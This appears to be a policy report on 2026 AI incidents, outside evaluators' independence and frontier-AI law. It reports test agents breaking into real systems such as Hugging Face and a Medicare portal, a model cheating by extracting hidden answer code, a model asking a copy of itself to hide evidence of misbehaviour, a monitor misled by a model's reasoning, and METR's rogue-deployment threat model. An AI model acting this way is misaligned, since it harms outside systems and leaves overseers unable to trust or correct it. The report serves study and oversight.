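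General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test, which might have caught the behaviour earlier.

AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the incident. It had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and never told the agents to leave real people alone. Some tasks were also misconfigured, so success within the rules appeared impossible to the agents.

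The main cause here was an error of judgement. Racing is a poor explanation because AISI has no product to sell, and unclear ownership does not explain much either, because AISI knew it was responsible for the test. The timing makes the error harder to excuse, since the behaviour began four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in and two days after Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests.

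### The Medicare portal and the time taken to disclose

In June 2026 an OpenAI model accessed an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government in September. A hearing followed in October.

The delays matter because a system's owner may need to change passwords, preserve records or warn users, and can't do so until they know something has happened. The table compares these delays with those in the other cases.

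| Case | When it happened | When the tester found out | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one organisation took longer to reach |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, where most of the activity took place, before AISI went public on 4 August |
| Medicare portal | June | August | September |

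In the Medicare case, better monitoring might have shortened the wait from June to August. The wait from August to September needs a different explanation, because OpenAI already knew. It may have spent that time establishing what its model had done, but a government can start protecting its systems before that work is complete. OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its role on the day it discovered the connection, so it was able to give early notice.

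The access happened before the Hugging Face break-in, so nothing OpenAI changed in July could have prevented it. But by August the company had learned how easily a model could reach outside systems unnoticed. The later delay is better evidence of a weak disclosure procedure than of a technical error. The dates alone do not show whether commercial pressure contributed to the delay.

### Why a test can need stronger containment than a product

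A model sold to customers usually has safeguards, such as filters, monitoring, and instructions about what it may do. Capability tests often run without some of these, as OpenAI's and AISI's did.

Suppose a product has three safeguards, each of which independently misses one dangerous action in ten. Together they let through one in 1,000. If testers switch off two of them, the third lets through one in ten, so containment has to stop 99% of those for the test to be as safe as the product.

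After the break-in, OpenAI's researchers repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software the company uses in Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to compromise systems outside the test could drop to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and they don't show that the product is safe in every situation, but they suggest how much protection the original test lacked.

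Safeguards are not always independent of the model they check. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The same mistaken belief could therefore defeat both the model's own caution and the monitor.

Testers have a reason to accept some of this risk. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. But people outside the test bear much of the risk and have no say in the decision. Testers should therefore have to justify internet access for each test, and a connection to a few approved sites will often be enough.

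A check on the finished model comes too late to prevent this kind of harm and may be done on the wrong model. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a safety case written only for its products would not have covered it. Some of the model's behavior had also developed during training. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased over training runs, partly because training had sometimes rewarded them. Agents had reached the internet during training in May, weeks before the ExploitGym run that led to the break-in.

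Even a careful test of the finished model can miss the behaviour. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules, but it has now added one. Passing it would show that a model can handle this situation, but the next test may involve a situation nobody has thought of.

### What developers and testers changed

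OpenAI tightened its containment and estimated that its new monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It is also building tools to stop a whole category of tests at once.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. The company also set requirements that outside partners must meet before testing unreleased models that lack safeguards against hacking.

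Irregular plans to agree on each test's setup with its customers in writing, and to recheck fictional names before every run. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also checking that agents can solve each task within the rules.

The written agreements and Anthropic's rules for partners address divided responsibility most directly. They will help only if someone also checks whether the test environment can reach the internet, since Irregular and Anthropic could agree in writing that a test has no internet access and still leave the connection on.

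OpenAI published its plans on 26 August, less than four weeks before another model's escape led to its 11-day pause.

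## How independent outside evaluators are

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators see much more of their work. Outside evaluators have no model to launch, so they have less reason than developers to rush a test or play down a bad result. But they usually need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model and to publish their findings, and some also take money from the developer.

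### From invitation to publication

The developer usually chooses the evaluator, and the two agree on what the evaluator will examine, how long it will have and what it must keep secret. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of work. Some evaluators run their own tests on an early checkpoint of the model. Others review the methods and results of OpenAI's tests, which is useful when repeating a test would take more computing power than an outsider has. Experts such as biologists try the model on problems in their field and judge how much it would help a beginner.

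Evaluators' access to a model varies by job. OpenAI has given some evaluators versions with fewer safeguards, and has let some read the model's chain of thought, which may reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose. Evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model and repeat any that went wrong, but they also take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch.

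Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts show that evaluators must get written approval before they publish. The contracts treat an unreleased model's output as confidential, along with anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using the model. An evaluator that finds an unreleased model lying to users therefore can't warn the public without OpenAI's consent. One excerpt makes an exception for results from the public version, but by then people are already using the model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

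### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a version without guardrails, along with the model's chain of thought and written answers to questions about risk.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts attempts that involve cheating.

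| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's evidence to reach it.

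METR depended even more on OpenAI for its view of the model's behaviour. OpenAI told it about incidents from internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it fairly reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, since a company that catches crude misbehaviour would probably catch something worse. But it warned that a later model might look better only because it had learned to evade the monitors. METR said an ordinary evaluation before release cannot rule this out, which would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

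OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover trade secrets and not conclusions about safety, and it says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The informal understanding held in this case, but METR's findings were mild, and a report that advised against release would have been a harder test.

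### The first Frontier Risk Report

A month earlier, METR had published a broader assessment on better terms, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using for their own work. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked which confidential details it could publish. It then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve.

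METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability, inclination and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the project without any public notice. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading a bad private report about its monitoring, readers would have seen a report on the four companies with better monitoring and would not have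 known about the fifth. There is no sign that this happened, but the terms allowed it.

To protect its working relationships with the companies, METR also left out, on its own initiative, some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to the main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This makes it easier to bring four rivals into one project. But customers can't use the report to choose the most careful developer, so it adds little to the commercial reward for being careful.

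METR was under similar pressure when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but extended the work to six days over three visits after noticing gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so they would have had a much poorer record under the original plan. After feedback from OpenAI, they changed the report's emphasis and tone, among other things. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

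### The promise of employee-like access

Embedded evaluators are meant to see what evaluators who are given only the finished model would miss. Some evidence suggests that working inside a company helps. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is probably that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change.

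Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

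The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Leaks are a real danger. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an employee who watches every interview will discourage colleagues from speaking freely. And if the ban on working for two developers at once applied to whole organisations, no one could repeat an exercise like the Frontier Risk Report with embedded staff.

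More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

#### What Anthropic has delivered

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had started work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute. The third tier, which so far seems to include only METR, adds access much like an employee's.

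Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The promise of publication without editorial control applies to METR's embedded team but not yet to SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is at an early stage of working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face is only in preliminary talks.

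Neither of the two assessments of Anthropic's work that METR published that autumn shows how the embedded arrangement will work, because both were done under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

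The other assessment was much more sensitive. Over 11 weeks, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's scores on a combined measure of model ability had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

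Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each reason mattered. METR did list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

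METR disagreed with Anthropic despite redaction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### What OpenAI has delivered

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November with four organisations, each of which has its own subject:

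- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It chooses its priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.
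- Transluce will review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's initial training, and look for what is missing or could be better.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI offer the clearest comparison with METR's at Anthropic. The table draws on accounts by Clubic and Reuters, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Apollo's announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

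| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and, by default, model architecture | Material relevant to agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo can suggest others |
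| Redactions | Narrow categories, agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Objecting to a redaction | METR can say publicly that it disagrees | Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions |

Apollo plans two reports and will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's intentions, whether hard tests can bring out this behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would show it.

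Apollo has to treat what employees tell it differently from what it finds in documents. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to point to something missing from the records.

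Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, she said. Under Apollo's agreement, if an employee not on the approved list makes contact, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could deter the employees with the most to say, especially so soon after OpenAI fired the three safety researchers.

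In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessment, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

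METR can now search the checkpoints and monitoring records of OpenAI's largest training run, which a visitor with a few days' access to a finished model could not have done. But Altman had promised access like an employee's, and METR, unlike an employee, needs permission to talk to most staff. Mowshowitz calls the agreements a welcome step that falls short of the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's promise. Anthropic has come closer to meeting its own pledge, though only with one evaluator.

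### Who pays and who chooses

Payment can influence an evaluator even if nobody asks for a favourable result. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, in money or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on what they find. But whether they are hired again might. For example, if an evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 on each job and hopes for five more from the same developer, a harsh report that raises the chance of losing that client from 10% to 40% reduces its expected profit by $300,000. Even if evaluators never consciously soften their reports, those that regularly upset their clients will find it harder to stay in business.

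METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. It can afford to do this without pay because it raised around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on companies for access, so it worried about its working relationships with them when it wrote the Frontier Risk Report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access "know that it comes at a cost".

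Anthropic says an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates, yet it will pay Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose business if a report frightened its customers. The plan may still be better than waiting for someone to create a public fund.

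Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but criticising a possible buyer is still awkward for an evaluator. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's agreement looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

A developer's choice of evaluator can distort results even if money doesn't influence the findings. Ten competent, honest evaluators could look at the same evidence and estimate the chance of a serious accident at anywhere from 1% to 10%, because they make different assumptions. If the developer learns which evaluator tends to give the lowest estimate and always hires that one, the public sees an honest but misleading report. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest how much results can depend on which reasonable assumptions are used.

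### The Gujarat experiment

Environmental auditing offers some of the best evidence on what happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required these plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported the readings to the regulator.

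The researchers randomly divided the plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), when 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

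The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus. That matters for AI because repeat measurements are difficult. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but two competent teams of AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model cheated, or how much it would help someone make a weapon. Another evaluator could still repeat part of an assessment under the same access and confidentiality terms. This would be especially useful for a report like METR's on Anthropic, where the public can't see most of the best evidence.

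Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they have different specialities, so drawing lots might send a biosecurity group to inspect a training run. A central fund could instead draw lots within each speciality, or choose the evaluator itself. Either method would stop the developer from picking the most lenient evaluator.

AI evaluators have not shown anything like the dishonesty the researchers found in Gujarat. METR has published conclusions that developers would not have liked. In May 2026, for example, it found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey (METR, 2026). For the best evaluators, independent funding would therefore probably do more to widen their access and let them speak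 bluntly than to prevent false reports. Independent funding could matter more for commercial firms that enter the field later and need repeat customers.

In Gujarat, the audit reports went to a regulator that could punish or close a plant, so plants had a reason to pollute less once the reports became accurate. A more accurate report on a frontier model goes first to the developer, which may not act on it.

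### What an evaluator can answer for

An evaluator that cannot stop a release cannot reasonably be responsible for the decision to go ahead. Anthropic said as much when it announced its partnership with Accenture, writing that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". The evaluator is responsible for testing competently and describing the result without encouraging people to read too much into it.

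In the Northgate example, the evaluator could have objected at the start to testing only English requests, and it should have reported that restriction next to the 97% refusal rate. If Northgate then quoted the 97% without the restriction, the evaluator should have been free to correct it publicly. A contract that requires the developer's approval for every publication can prevent such a correction.

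An evaluator is also responsible for lending its name to an evaluation. If the developer withholds the checkpoints or records that matter most, the evaluator can decline to give a conclusion and say why, but only if it negotiated the right to disclose a refusal before starting work. METR's right to question Anthropic's redactions and Apollo's right to report a missing confirmation are useful because they let readers know that something is missing, even if not what it is.

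A serious danger discovered just before release is harder to deal with. The evaluator can tell the developer's staff and, if it has access, the board. If the developer decides to release the model anyway, confidentiality may prevent the evaluator from telling anyone else until the harm has begun. One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published allows disclosures required by law or court order. A legal duty to report serious dangers to a government body would therefore allow an evaluator under such a contract to warn that body.

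## What governments test and what the law requires

Government testers in the United States and Britain see unreleased models because developers have agreed to show them, and they cannot stop a company from releasing one. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but these mostly require developers to explain how they will manage serious risks and to follow those plans. None of these governments requires developers to get its approval before releasing a frontier model, the way aviation regulators must approve an airliner.

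### Testing by agreement

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to new terms in May 2026.

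NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers often remove some or all of the model's safeguards before testing. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer. OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that nobody can fully study the risk of nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

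By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI finds that a model can help a beginner make a nerve agent, it can warn the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

CAISI also helps build new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI. They are realistic questions that either a student or a poisoner might ask. Scale tried them on roughly 30 frontier models, which typically got about half right, while the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that the answer could be misused. A correct answer doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the chemistry,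 so the scores measure only part of the risk.

CAISI has little money for this work. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Buying 20 unpublished software flaws to build one good hacking test would use 10% to 20% of that budget, at the prices Chris Canal quoted. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. One lasted only days in the spring of 2026, and the next resigned after a few months.

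In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's arrangement with the White House was also changing, and that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to an office there. Critics fear the White House could soften or bury findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but does the same job.

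Britain's AISI has more money but depends on foreign companies for the models it tests. It too gets access before release under voluntary agreements, and it tests what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The Indian Express reports that AISI published a letter that month saying Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

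Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in October that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's access therefore depends on the developers' goodwill, and probably on Washington's as well.

### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". These partners would get early access so that they could, for example, fix weaknesses in a power grid's software. Many people describe the order as a 30-day government review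 before public release, but participation would be voluntary, and the 30-day limit applies to access before release to these partners.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could have the model from 1 September, 30 days before the partners and two months before the public. The order sets no separate review period for a model released to everyone at once. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still meet the order's terms.

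The framework applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of hacking ability. A model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers would therefore not qualify, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

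The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can decline to take part, or it can take part and release its model whatever the government finds.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the scheme to mandatory Biden-era requirements, which Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

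Officials finished the framework in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for the hacking tests, because developers could train a model to do badly on them, but it is harder to justify for basic terms such as what happens after an alarming result. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, called the framework secretive and pressed the government to explain it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argued more generally that nobody should accept claims about AI based solely on trust in institutions when they could ask for evidence that others can verify.

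### Federal advice after the break-ins

In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for developers who train and test powerful models. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the practices, many of which correspond to something that went wrong that summer.

The agencies recommend infrastructure that staff use once and discard, unlike OpenAI's shared service. They also recommend blocking all network access except to approved addresses, which would have closed the connection that Irregular left open. After an incident, a developer would restart its agents only after senior leaders had accepted the risk and the developer had confirmed that its monitors, logs and shutdown controls worked.

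The agencies also ask developers to report near misses to CAISI and the NSA. An early report might have spared some of Irregular's customers. But a developer that reports a near miss gives officials, and possibly journalists, bad news they would not otherwise have had. Voluntary reporting may therefore work best for incidents that would have become public anyway.

### What the laws require

Laws can require what is voluntary under these agreements. The table covers the three main laws and shows New York's in the amended form due to take effect in January 2027.

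| Law | Who must test, and when | Who checks | What the developer reports | Staff who report dangers | Maximum fine | Training runs and internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models, before release in the EU and at intervals during a model's life | The European Commission, and often outside evaluators under the Code | A risk report on each model, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU whistleblower law protects them | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Training counts if the model is heading for the EU market. Purely internal models mostly fall outside |
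| California's SB 53 | Large developers, at the stages set in their own published framework | The attorney general enforces the law, but it requires no outside audit | Test results at release, critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Employers may not punish certain safety staff, and large developers need an anonymous channel | $1 million per violation | Internal deployment counts. Training counts mainly where the developer's framework includes it |
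| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general enforcing | Much as in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Only the state's general employment law protects them | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Much as in California |

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model (including by red-teaming it), reduce the serious risks, and protect the model from theft.

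These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. No other body in the table has a clear power to take a model away from customers. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so it would probably use that power after release.

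The day before Trump signed his order, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to the company's Mythos model, according to PPC Land. Two months later, it could have demanded access instead. But that power is useful only if the Commission has people who know how to test the model, and good testers are as scarce in Brussels as elsewhere.

The Act gives little detail about how to test. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies that detail, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply. Signatories agree to assess risk throughout a model's life. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act but has to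 show compliance another way.

#### California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would be exempt from them, even if it trained one of the most capable models in the world.

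A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the law leaves most of the content to the developer. In the Northgate example, the company could have complied by writing that it tests in English for attacks on water supplies, and then doing so. Publishing the framework would still have helped, because an outsider who read it might have noticed the gap and asked about Portuguese.

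A published framework also makes it harder to drop a promise quietly. If a company promises four weeks of red-teaming in its framework and allows only one, it has broken the law. It can still change the framework, but it must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

The fine's small size weakens this pressure. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. The Californian fine might still matter because of the publicity around it, or because an investigation could turn up evidence for larger claims.

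SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to an outside safety organisation, so it would probably not have protected the three researchers whom OpenAI fired for allegedly sharing confidential information with one, whatever the company's real motive was.

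SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the people who do the checking. As Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have given developers a financial reason to seek a certificate. But if they could choose among the licensed bodies, they would also have had a reason to pick the most lenient, as the industrial plants in Gujarat apparently did.

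The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. This is closer to how accountants are regulated than how aircraft are. Registration would make dishonest auditors easier to trace, but it wouldn't give auditors access to a developer's records.

#### New York

New York's legislature originally passed a tougher RAISE Act, which banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and the final version drops the ban. The ban would have required a court or regulator to judge whether a model was safe enough. Under the final law, they mainly have to judge whether the developer did what it had promised and told the state about it.

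New York adds a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a specialised office that can make rules. A company that operates in both states will probably follow the shorter deadline everywhere. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315.

### How OpenAI reads its duties

OpenAI keeps its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for Californian and European law, separate from its Preparedness Framework, and the two define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the Frontier Governance Framework sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

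The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but the EU's Code treats manipulation as a systemic risk, so a different document now covers it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for a campaign that becomes visible only across thousands of accounts, but it also means OpenAI does less work before a launch.

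The steps before release are much like those in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may treat a model as having reached a new level of danger if it can't rule that out. If the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, staff write down why, including what might later make that reasoning wrong.

The laws allow OpenAI to decide what is acceptable, as it did before they existed, even though this is the most important judgement. It is hard to see how the laws could avoid this without giving regulators a standard that nobody has yet agreed on.

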